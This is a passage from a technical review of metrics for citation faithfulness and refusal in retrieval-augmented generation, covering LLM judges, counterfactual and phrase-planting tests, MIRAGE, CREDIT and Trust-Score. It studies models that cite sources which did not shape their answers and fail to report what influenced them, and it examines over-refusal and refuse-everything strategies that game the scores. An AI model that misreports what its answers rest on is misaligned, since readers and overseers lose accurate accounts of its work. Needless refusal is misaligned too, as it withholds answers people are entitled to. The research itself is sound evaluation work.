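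These figures exclude the 72 of 480 examples for which the judge returned no usable score. If the excluded examples were harder than average, the figures are too high. Giving each a score of 0.5 lowers the four results by 0.02 to 0.03. The judge might have done better with the full evidence, because the prompt included only the first 1,500 characters, which is less than the average length in LFQA. The judge cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers, and its ratings can change from one run to the next.

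Two language models can agree with each other and still often disagree with human labels, so their agreement can't replace those labels. On 160 examples, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83, but with the human labels at only about 0.47. On ExpertQA, they matched the human labels in 58% and 63% of cases.

Some of these disagreements come from problems with the labels. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed 26.8% of them to a mismatch in evidence, since the annotators had often read the whole web page while the model got only an excerpt. Most of the other errors were real mistakes over details, such as accepting "became a traitor" when the evidence described a leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that about 16% of the examples they drew from 14 fact-checking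 benchmarks were ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change the ranking of the models they tested.

Human judges also misread passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 submissions to a shared evaluation of retrieval-augmented systems. Their judgments differed mainly on partial support. An independent person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

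Results from 2026 vary with the task. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026), experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same claims in long research reports. They agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on precision, and the model was usually more lenient. But in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-based systems, the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority vote of three annotators at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a judge for Chinese legal reports agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.82. Each of these last two studies tested its judge on its own material with its own label definitions, which probably explains more of the difference than the choice of model does.

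### Partial support

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested 25 automatic evaluators on CAQA, a benchmark that labels citations as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. They took facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and had ChatGPT write them up as citations. To make a partially supportive citation, they deleted a fact that the answer needs. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation includes only the fact that he stars in the film.

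Because a program assigned the labels, Hu and colleagues had people relabel 300 examples. The evaluators' scores under the two sets of labels correlated at 0.97, so the automatic labels are good enough for comparing evaluators.

Without examples in the prompt, the highest F1 for recognising partial support was GPT-4's 0.456, compared with 0.771 for full support. Adding a few examples raised the partial-support score to 0.520. The evaluators often mistook partial support for full support, especially when the answer and the citation shared keywords.

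TRUE underestimated how often citations supported the answers, while GPT-4 overestimated it. On 200 partially supportive examples, people judged that the citations supported 58% of the individual facts in the answers. The figure was 84% with GPT-4 as the judge and 44% with TRUE, which Hu and colleagues call AutoIS. Replacing TRUE with a prompted language model could therefore raise a system's citation scores without any change in its answers.

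After training on CAQA, all the listed models had an F1 above 0.90 for partial support. But one of them, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.24 on the same measure when tested on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE.

TRUE was right on only 54% of the same 215 examples, compared with 85.1% in ALCE's own check. The new sample may contain harder cases, which could explain the difference. Even on ALCE's material, TRUE's accuracy can vary from one sample to another.

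### Strict and lenient judges

AUROC measures how well a scorer ranks examples, but a citation score also depends on where the judge draws the line between supported and unsupported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, where they ran five judges on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The judges marked between about 3% and about 18% of the citations as unsupported.

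The judges were also tested on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The most lenient judge, AttrScore, approved 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest, an entailment model, approved 25% of the supported claims and rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. Their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90, so the two ranked the claims about equally well and differed mainly in their threshold for approval.

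A judge's strictness also varies between datasets. The entailment model rejected three quarters of the supported SciFact claims but at most about 18% of all citations in the scientific answers. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) similarly found that the most common mistake on SciFact was excessive caution, while on LLM-AggreFact it was being misled by shared words.

A threshold tuned on one dataset can fail on another. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the cited passage was an unrelated one from the same paper. The same threshold caught only 37% of unsupported claims in SciFact, where the evidence is on topic but does not support the claim. In real citation errors, the cited evidence is often on topic too.

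### Reading a rise in citation F1

A simple model shows how these errors affect a score. Suppose every sentence has a citation, and let $T$ be the true share of supported sentences. If the judge approves a share $a$ of the supported sentences and a share $b$ of the unsupported ones, the measured citation recall is

$$
M = aT + b(1 - T).
$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two systems, the measured difference is $(a - b)$ times the true difference. An imperfect judge then shrinks the difference but still ranks the systems correctly, as long as $a$ is greater than $b$. With TRUE's rates, a real gain of 10 points would appear as a gain of about 7 points on AttributedQA and 1 point on ExpertQA.

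At those ExpertQA rates, measured recall would also stay between 36% and 45%, however good or bad the citations were. A score outside this range would mean that TRUE's error rates on the tested answers differ from those on ExpertQA, and measuring them would require human labels.

A rise in the score is harder to interpret when $a$ and $b$ change along with the system. This can happen if training changes how the model writes, for example by making it copy phrases from its sources that the judge can match more easily, or if the model starts refusing some kinds of question. Suppose that 60% of a model's sentences are supported on every kind of question. TRUE would give a recall of 39% on material like LFQA and 63% on material like HAGRID. If each kind of material accounts for half of the model's sentences, the average is 51%. If the model then refuses half of the LFQA-like material, the average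 rises to 55%, although the true share of supported sentences is still 60%.

Without validation on the dataset, a rise in citation F1 therefore shows only that the judge accepted more of the citations it was given. A large rise on a fixed set of answered questions, with little change in writing style, is still decent evidence of better support. In ALCE's check, TRUE's scores and the annotators' scores ranked the systems in the same order on both datasets, including ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, which were more than 20 points apart. A rise of a few points is much weaker evidence, especially if the model also answers fewer questions.

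Checking a judge's accuracy takes a fairly small number of human labels. *Verified Misguidance* reports human labels for 200 examples in each of its five tasks. A sample of that size estimates a judge's accuracy to within about five percentage points. To check a reported improvement, the sample would need answers from both before and after training, so that the judge's error rates on each could be compared.

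## Whether a cited source shaped the answer

Even a perfect support judge could not detect whether a model used the document it cites. If the model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree, it gets the same citation scores as if it had taken the answer from the document.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for citing a document that supports the answer but did not shape it. They define a citation as faithful if the document was in the prompt, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Citation F1 measures only whether the document supports the claim. Testing the causal condition, called causal faithfulness, takes at least two runs of the model because it depends on what the model would have written with different documents.

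### Two counterfactual tests

Suppose a model answers that the United States declared independence in 1776 and cites a passage that gives the year. The simplest test is to remove that passage and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the passage influenced it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have already known the year or another passage may contain it. When two passages give the year, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter even if the model relied on both.

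A researcher can instead change the fact, replacing 1776 with 1779 in every passage, and repeat the question. A model that now answers 1779 is following the passages, while one that still answers 1776 is relying on its training. This works even when several passages repeat the fact, because the edit changes every copy. But the edited passages conflict with what the model learned in training, which is rare in ordinary retrieval. A model might therefore reject the altered date even though it follows its passages in normal use.

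### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues left the editing test to future work because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes. They instead tested a consequence of faithfulness, that adding irrelevant material should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same.

The researchers used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They ran it on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for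 the actor's name, alongside the two it had cited before.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Phrase recurred in the new answer | Model cited the document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

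In one condition, the model cited the planted document 57% of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure the share of unfaithful citations in normal use.

Some of the altered documents may also have deserved the citation, since a passage about the *Rocky* films that ends in "Carl Weathers" gives a reader some reason to connect the two. To check this, the researchers took the cases where the model had cited an altered document and gave it only that document. The model reproduced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given the documents it had originally cited. The altered documents were therefore a third to a half as effective as the genuine ones, although the model may have produced some of these answers from memory.

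Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. On Natural Questions, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14%. The rate was 15% on HAGRID, 9% on QAMPARI and 3% on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the web. In the control, the model never cited that passage for the claim.

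These rates are far below 57%, probably in part because of the citation format. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the bait. Command-R+ cited about three documents per phrase and could add another. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, while Wallat and colleagues excluded claims whose wording did not recur.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing a passage with planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In their main example, the question was who plays the Joker, and they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman episode featuring the character. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The planting tests are good evidence that matching words attract citations, but weak evidence that the answers came from memory.

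The same study tested three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. The agents took the bait about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The comparison was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the training is unlikely to have produced a big improvement.

### Changing the fact in every passage

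Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the editing test on ASQA with six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it throughout the passages. Their first version left the titles unedited, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the true year, and a model that took the year from the title appeared to be answering from memory. After they corrected this, the share of answers attributed to memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

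The corrected rates ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate tended to rise with size and reached 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for shifts of two to five years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off is sensible, so the lower figure is a better estimate of how often the model ignores a plausible document.

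The models cited sources for answers from memory as often as for other answers. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not separate these claims from the rest. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, since a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation does not fit their experiment, because after the edit no passage contained the remembered number, and an accurate entailment model should have rejected the citations as unsupported. The result is better evidence that the entailment models miss a changed number, which is a problem for ordinary citation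 scores too.

Their data also show that the two counterfactual tests can disagree, as they do on 45% of the 425 claims. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 claims. For 191 of those, it still adopted the false number when the passages contained it. A removal test would suggest that the passages had no influence on these 191 answers, because the model gives the same answer without them, but the editing test shows that they did.

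### Tracing influence inside the model

Rerunning a model for every combination of words or sentences in its documents would take far too long. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) proposed MIRAGE, a method that estimates influence from the model's own calculations. It needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. MIRAGE works on a finished answer in three steps.

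1. **Find the answer tokens that depend on the documents.** A token is a word or part of a word. For each answer token $y_i$, MIRAGE computes the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents in the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P^i_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}\right).$$

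The version that needs no human labels keeps the tokens whose $m_i$ is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

2. **Find the document tokens responsible.** For each token it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token $\tilde{y}_i$ that the model would have produced without the documents. It then scores every document token $c_j$ by how strongly a small change in that token's input vector would affect the gap between the two probabilities, with the documents in the prompt:

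$$a_{ij} = \left\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(\tilde{y}_i)\big) \right\rVert_2.$$

3. **Turn the scores into citations.** MIRAGE keeps the document tokens with the highest scores, either the top three or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. A sentence gets all the citations of its tokens.

In the paper's illustration, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents. The word "few" in document 1 gets a high score, so the sentence cites document 1.

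To test MIRAGE on ELI5, Qi and colleagues replaced the citations that two chat models had written with citations generated by MIRAGE. Citation F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr and from 26.0 to 27.6 for LLaMA 2, both with 7 billion parameters. These results are mainly of historical interest because both models, when asked to cite, had left more than half of their sentences without a citation, and current models rarely leave out that many.

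The test also measured the wrong property for a claim about influence, because its judge, TRUE, checks whether a document supports a sentence. A method that identified the influential documents perfectly would lose points whenever the model had relied on a document that did not support its sentence. Qi and colleagues say they do not aim to claim optimal faithfulness, and they offer a few examples as evidence of faithfulness.

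One of those examples can count against the method. The answer says that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, while document 3 says that entering a code stops the siren. MIRAGE cites nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document does not support the sentence. But the wording is so similar that the model may well have taken it from document 3. If so, a method that measures influence should have cited that document.

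The later results from Abbas and colleagues suggest a limit to the first step. They found that comparing a token's probabilities with and without the documents was the best of ten ways to separate remembered answers from document-based ones, with an average AUROC of 0.79. For answers that Qwen2.5-7B could already give without the documents, the AUROC of a closely related signal was only 0.65. A document that confirms a fact the model has already learned barely shifts the probabilities, so the signal mostly reflects that earlier learning.

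van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it one-sentence documents such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", copied internal activations between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents, and recorded which copies switched the citation on or off. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's representation of the answer mattered less than they expected, which suggests that citing can run in parallel with answering. This fits the planting results, although it comes from one model and very simple documents.

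### Training a model to report influence

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report what influenced their answers. Their method, CREDIT, has the model end each answer with a line that either names the supplied information it relied on or reads "none".

The training labels come from a removal test. Let $a_s$ be the answer that a piece of information $s$ points to, and let $a$ be the model's answer with $s$ in the prompt. The researchers then sample four answers without $s$ and count how many match $a_s$. If $c$ is that number, the label is

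$$
\text{influence}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \leq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \neq a_s \text{ or } c \geq 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

CREDIT keeps the model's reasoning and answer, rewrites only the final line to match the label, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The training examples include users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. After the final lines were shuffled among the examples, the trained model's reports about users' suggestions were no better than chance, so the gain depends on the labels and not just on learning the format.

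A test of this on retrieved text used 200 science questions from FaithEval, each with a passage that argues for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where the passage influenced its answer and 65% of cases where it did not. After training, those rates fell to 86–92% and 21–38% across three runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of cases, rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84, where 0.50 is chance.

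For FaithEval, Zhou and colleagues based each label on one rerun without the passage, rather than four reruns. This is probably a minor problem, since one rerun gave nearly the same labels as four when they checked this on users' suggestions.

A bigger problem is that FaithEval probably contains few cases of post-rationalisation, in which the answer and the document agree. A model would rarely arrive at the passage's wrong answer by itself, so in most cases where the passage didn't influence the answer, the model presumably rejected it. The model can get those cases right just by noticing that its answer differs from the passage's. The best evidence on agreeing answers comes from users' suggestions, where training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77.

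A second set of retrieved documents, RAMDocs, had only five to eight influential cases, too few to score. CREDIT is also less accurate when information competes, as it often does among five retrieved passages. With two conflicting pieces of information, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.75, below the 0.84 achieved by crediting whichever piece matched the answer.

Without such training, even recent commercial models are poor at reporting what influenced their answers. The best of 11 models scored 0.66 on reporting the influence of users' suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged an influential suggestion only 10% of the time.

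### What a reader needs from a citation

A reader who only wants to verify a claim may not care how the model arrived at it. If the cited document supports the claim, it is evidence whether or not the model used it to write the answer. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date and then looks up a book to cite has done nothing wrong.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced it. In their work, the latter usually means training data. Verifying a claim requires only corroborative attribution. For example, it helps a lawyer check that a legal document written by a model follows local law, while contributive attribution shows which documents the text draws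 on.

Agreement between a model's memory and a document can even be stronger evidence than an answer copied from the document. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about users' suggestions. If a model would have given the same answer without the suggestion, it corroborates the user independently.

Wallat and colleagues reply that legal and medical documents are often too complex for simple checks of whether they support an answer, so readers need a guarantee that the model used the source. This argument is not very convincing, because a model can use a document and still misread it. Knowing that the document influenced the answer therefore doesn't make readers any safer if they can't judge the document themselves.

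Whether a source influenced the answer matters more when documents change. If a medical guideline lowers a recommended dose, a model that answers from memory may repeat the old dose and cite the new guideline, as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Seljuk Empire. Citation scores from before the change would not reveal this problem, because the remembered dose and the guideline still agreed, but the editing test can reveal it in advance.

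A model that chooses citations to fit a remembered answer may ignore a retrieved document that contradicts it. ALCE's citation recall and precision are measured only against the cited documents, so omitting the contradicting document does not lower either score. A reader who follows the citation finds support for the claim but does not learn that the sources disagree.

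## Labelling unanswerable questions and scoring refusals

Citation scores cover only the answers a model gives. To score its refusals too, an evaluator must first decide which questions can be answered from the retrieved documents. Song and colleagues make that decision part of Trust-Score, which averages one score for refusals, one for correct answers and one for citations. Later studies that use Trust-Score as their overall measure include *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) and *CAGE* (2026).

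### Which questions count as answerable

Every test question comes with reference claims. In ASQA these are the expected short answers, in QAMPARI the items in the answer list, and in ELI5 and ExpertQA three statements drawn from a reference answer. Song and colleagues label a question answerable if some of the retrieved documents support at least one reference claim. Otherwise they label it unanswerable, and the correct response is a refusal.

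For short answers, the check first searches the documents for the exact text of the claim. If the text appears, TRUE, the entailment model that also scores the citations, tests whether the document supports the claim. The question goes in front of the claim so that TRUE is not given a bare number. If the text does not appear, the claim counts as missing and TRUE does not run.

One question is how many state parks Virginia has, and the expected answer is 38. The retrieved passage contains "38" only in a mention of 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. A text search alone would label the question answerable, but it is labelled unanswerable because, according to TRUE, the passage does not support the claim that Virginia has 38 state parks.

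This second step changes many labels. With it, ASQA has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions. Without it, the numbers are 779 and 169, so half of the 338 questions labelled unanswerable have an expected answer somewhere in the text of their documents. Dropping the step in QAMPARI raises the number of answerable questions from 295 to 586.

It is unclear how many of the 169 relabelled ASQA questions are like the Virginia one. Song and colleagues support the step with that single example, and TRUE wrongly rejected between 14% and 55% of supported sentences in tests by Li and colleagues. *Sufficient Context* (2024) also used TRUE, to decide whether retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question, and found that a probability cut-off of 0.05 best matched human labels. A plain yes or no corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.5, which would reject many of the texts that the lower one accepts.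 Some of the 169 questions are therefore probably answerable.

The first step can also miss answers, because a document may state the answer in different words. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports a similar problem with a scorer for LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations. The scorer could credit a refusal whenever the expected answer did not appear word for word in the retrieved text, even if the text paraphrased it.

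Questions whose answers depend on two documents may also be mislabelled. Song and colleagues describe a procedure for labelling their training data in which TRUE checks one document at a time. In the earlier example about the director of *Parasite*, one passage names him and another gives his birth year. Neither passage alone supports the claim that the director of *Parasite* was born in 1969, so this procedure could label the question unanswerable even though a reader could answer it using both.

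### Precision and recall for both decisions

Let $A_g$ be the set of answerable questions and $A_r$ the set that the model answers, with $\neg A_g$ and $\neg A_r$ for the unanswerable and refused questions. Precision for refusals is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused:

$$
P_{\text{ref}} = \frac{|\neg A_r \cap \neg A_g|}{|\neg A_r|}, \qquad R_{\text{ref}} = \frac{|\neg A_r \cap \neg A_g|}{|\neg A_g|}.
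$$

The same two measures apply to answering:

$$
P_{\text{ans}} = \frac{|A_r \cap A_g|}{|A_r|}, \qquad R_{\text{ans}} = \frac{|A_r \cap A_g|}{|A_g|}.
$$

Each pair has a harmonic mean, $F1_{\text{ref}}$ and $F1_{\text{ans}}$, and the refusal score is the average of the two:

$$
F1_{GR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{ref}} + F1_{\text{ans}}\right).
$$

As an example, the counts below are calculated from the percentages that Song and colleagues report for GPT-4 on ASQA with a prompt that asks for refusals.

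| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 583 | 240 | 823 |
| Refused | 27 | 98 | 125 |
| Total | 610 | 338 | 948 |

GPT-4 refused 125 questions, and 98 of them were unanswerable, a precision of 78.4%. But there were 338 unanswerable questions in total, so its recall is only 29.0%, and $F1_{\text{ref}}$ is 42.33. For answering, precision is 70.8% and recall is 95.6%, which gives an $F1_{\text{ans}}$ of 81.37. The refusal score is the average of the two F1 scores, 61.85.

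Averaging the two F1 scores penalises both refusing too much and answering too much. Some other evaluations use only the first score. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an F1 score with refusal as the positive class. If most questions in a test set are unanswerable, a model can do well on that measure by refusing everything. A model that refused every question in QAMPARI would score 82.70.

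### Answering everything and refusing everything

A model that answers every ASQA question has an answering precision of 610/948 and a recall of 1, so its $F1_{\text{ans}}$ is 78.31. It never refuses, so its $F1_{\text{ref}}$ is 0 and its refusal score is 39.15. A model that refuses every question has an $F1_{\text{ref}}$ of 52.57, an $F1_{\text{ans}}$ of 0 and a refusal score of 26.28.

On QAMPARI the order reverses, with 22.78 for answering everything and 41.35 for refusing everything. Neither strategy involves reading a document, so the reversal comes entirely from the mix of questions. If $p$ is the share of answerable questions, the two scores are

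$$
\text{answer everything: } \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{refuse everything: } \frac{1-p}{2-p}.
$$

They are equal, at 33.3, when half of the questions are answerable. The last two rows of the table use labels from text search alone.

| Test set | Answerable | Answer everything | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 39.15 | 26.28 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 22.78 | 41.35 |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 17.15 | 44.23 |
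| ExpertQA | 31.4% | 23.92 | 40.67 |
| ASQA, text search only | 82.2% | 45.11 | 15.13 |
| QAMPARI, text search only | 58.6% | 36.95 | 29.28 |

Dropping the entailment check is enough to make answering everything the better strategy on QAMPARI, although the questions and documents are the same.

Answering at random, with probability equal to the share $p$ of answerable questions, scores higher than either of these blind strategies. $F1_{\text{ans}}$ is then about $p$ and $F1_{\text{ref}}$ about $1-p$, so the refusal score is about 50 on every test set. No other random rate does better. A model therefore needs to score above 50 to show that it can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and GPT-4's 61.85 is less impressive than a comparison with 39.15 suggests.

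The answered ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers, doesn't show by itself whether the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When prompted with examples, Phi3.5-mini answered 63.19% of the ASQA questions, close to the 64.3% that are answerable. But it answered 64.6% of the answerable questions and 60.7% of the unanswerable ones, so it was choosing almost at random which to answer. Its refusal score was 51.95.

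The choice of labels can also change which of two real models scores higher on refusal. With the full labels on ASQA, LLaMA-3-8b scored 55.62 under a prompt that did not ask for refusals, and the version that Song and colleagues trained to refuse scored 65.49. With labels from text search alone, the same responses scored 64.47 and 57.60. Song and colleagues write that the overall trends hold under both sets of labels. In this case, the trained model does keep the higher total Trust-Score, but its lead shrinks from 10.7 points to 3.1.

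### Correct answers that the documents contain

For ASQA, Gao and colleagues measure correctness by the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's text, whatever their source. If a question has four expected answers and the documents contain two, a model that uses only the documents can score at most 0.5, while one that adds the other two from memory can score 1. This older measure therefore rewards parametric knowledge, which is why ChatGPT could score almost as well on ASQA without documents as with five. The maximum score for a model that uses only the documents also varies by question, because retrieval finds all the answers to some questions and few of the answers to others.

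Song and colleagues remove the claims that the documents do not support before they calculate the score. Let $A_G$ be the reference claims for a question, $A_D$ the claims that the documents support and $A_R$ the claims in the response. For question $q$, the score is the share of the supported reference claims that the response contains:

$$
AC^q = \frac{|A_R \cap (A_D \cap A_G)|}{|A_D \cap A_G|}.
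$$

In the example, both models now score 1 if they give the two answers in the documents. The two recalled answers earn nothing.

The score for a whole dataset again has a precision and a recall form. Both start from the sum of $AC^q$ over the answerable questions that the model answered. $P_{AC}$ divides this sum by the number of answered questions, and $R_{AC}$ divides it by the number of answerable ones. Answering an unanswerable question lowers $P_{AC}$, because it adds to the number of answered questions but not to the sum. Refusing an answerable question usually lowers $R_{AC}$, because the model loses any credit the answer would have earned. $F1_{AC}$ is the harmonic mean of $P_{AC}$ and $R_{AC}$.

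The formula simplifies. If $c$ is the average of $AC^q$ over the answerable questions that the model answered, then

$$
F1_{AC} = c \times F1_{\text{ans}}.
$$

GPT-4's answers to answerable ASQA questions contained 77.4% of the claims available in the documents. Multiplying this share by its $F1_{\text{ans}}$ of 81.37 gives 62.96, the $F1_{AC}$ that Song and colleagues report. The correctness score therefore partly measures refusal as well, because a model that gets better at choosing which questions to answer gets a higher $F1_{AC}$ even if each of its answers stays the same.

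This dependence can also favour models that answer too many questions. On ASQA, answering every question gives an $F1_{\text{ans}}$ of 78.31, which is hard for a more selective model to beat. Song and colleagues criticise $R_{AC}$ for the same reason, since it never falls when a model answers more questions.

The new score also doesn't fully exclude memory, because the model earns credit for a claim in the documents whether it read the claim there or already knew it. Song and colleagues therefore measure the share of the model's output on unanswerable questions made up of correct claims that the documents lack. On ASQA, this share was 12.71% for GPT-4 and 9.74% for GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that the measure captures only part of the reliance on memory.

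### Questions with half an answer

A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in its answer, so the documents answer many of these questions only in part. For example, if the answer to a QAMPARI question is a list of ten films and the documents mention one, the question is labelled answerable. A model that names only that film gets full marks for correctness, even if it presents the film as the complete list.

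*RefusalBench* (2025) applies the opposite rule. Its prompt instructs the model to answer only if the search results provide a complete answer, and otherwise to return only a refusal code. Naming the one film would therefore be wrong under *RefusalBench*, although it would be right under Trust-Score.

Partial evidence is common when a question draws on several documents. *The RAT* (2026) divides retrieval results into failure, partial success and success. On HotpotQA, where every question has two relevant documents, partial successes reached 56.47% with one retriever. Partial retrieval can still allow a complete answer, since one of the two documents may be enough.

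The choice of rule can change the number of over-refusals several times over. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions from 245 Korean regional policy reports. A simple retrieval system refused 18 of 90 questions that the collection could answer. In 8 of those refusals, it had retrieved at least one of the passages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and in 1 it had retrieved all of them. The number of over-refusals is 18 if the answer only has to be in the collection, about 8 if the system must have retrieved at least one relevant passage, and perhaps only 1 if it must have retrieved all the evidence. The last two figures are rough, because other retrieved passages may also have contained the answer.

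For most readers, the best response to a partly answerable question would give the part that the documents support and say what is missing. Trust-Score gives no credit for saying what is missing. A sentence such as "The documents do not mention any other films" would even lower citation recall, because it has no citation. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) evaluates partly covered questions part by part, which makes it possible to score both the supported answer and the statement of what is missing.

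### Recognising refusals and hedges

Song and colleagues detect refusals in one of two ways, depending on the prompt. One prompt tells the model to reply only with a fixed apology if the documents lack the answer. They detect these refusals by fuzzy text matching, which looks for the part of the response most similar to the apology. Under their default prompt, which does not mention refusals, models decline in their own words and the matching works poorly, so they use GPT-4o to classify the responses.

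The paper illustrates the problem with a question about who killed the man in *Thelma and Louise*. The model replied that no specific character is identified as the killer, described a shootout and a crash at the end of the film, and added that the search results gave no clear answer. Text matching did not detect a refusal, but a human and GPT-4o both labelled the response as one. That label is reasonable because the response never names a killer, but it also excludes the response's claims about the film from the citation score.

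Text matching can also make the opposite mistake and count an answer as a refusal, because it finds the fixed apology even when an answer follows. The published results suggest that some models often apologised and then answered anyway. Qwen-2.5-3b was counted as answering 27.43% of the ASQA questions, yet its responses contained 33.55% of the expected short answers, averaged over all questions. If refusals contained no answers, the second figure could not exceed the first. LLaMA-2-7b was counted as refusing every question, but its responses still contained 12.78% of the expected answers.

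A language model that judges refusals needs a definition of refusal, and definitions differ. The judge in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the response says that the context does not provide an answer or that the model's knowledge is limited. Under the second condition, a response that says the model's knowledge is limited and then guesses could count as a refusal.

Khoeurn and colleagues avoid the forced choice by coding responses as refusals, hedges or answers. A hedge says that evidence is missing but still offers related information, such as a figure for a neighbouring year. Their rule searches for fixed Korean phrases and counts a response as a clean refusal only if it is shorter than 400 characters. The rule matched 67 of 80 human ratings of whether a response to an unanswerable question was a refusal, and the language model that graded the answers matched 45.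 Nobody checked by hand how the rule separates hedges from answers.

Which system scores higher at refusing depends on whether hedges count as refusals. In the first run, the five-stage system MARO hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions and answered the tenth. It also hedged on one of the 90 answerable questions. The Trust-Score formula gives it a refusal score of 94.4 if hedges count as refusals and 47.4 if they count as answers. The simple retrieval system refused all ten unanswerable questions and 18 answerable ones without hedging, so it scores 70.8 either way. With only ten unanswerable questions, these scores are weak evidence of how the systems would compare on a larger test, but the same ambiguity would arise there.

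### Combining the three scores

Trust-Score is the unweighted average of the refusal score, the correctness score and citation F1, which Song and colleagues write as $F1_{GC}$:

$$
\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{GR} + F1_{AC} + F1_{GC}\right).
$$

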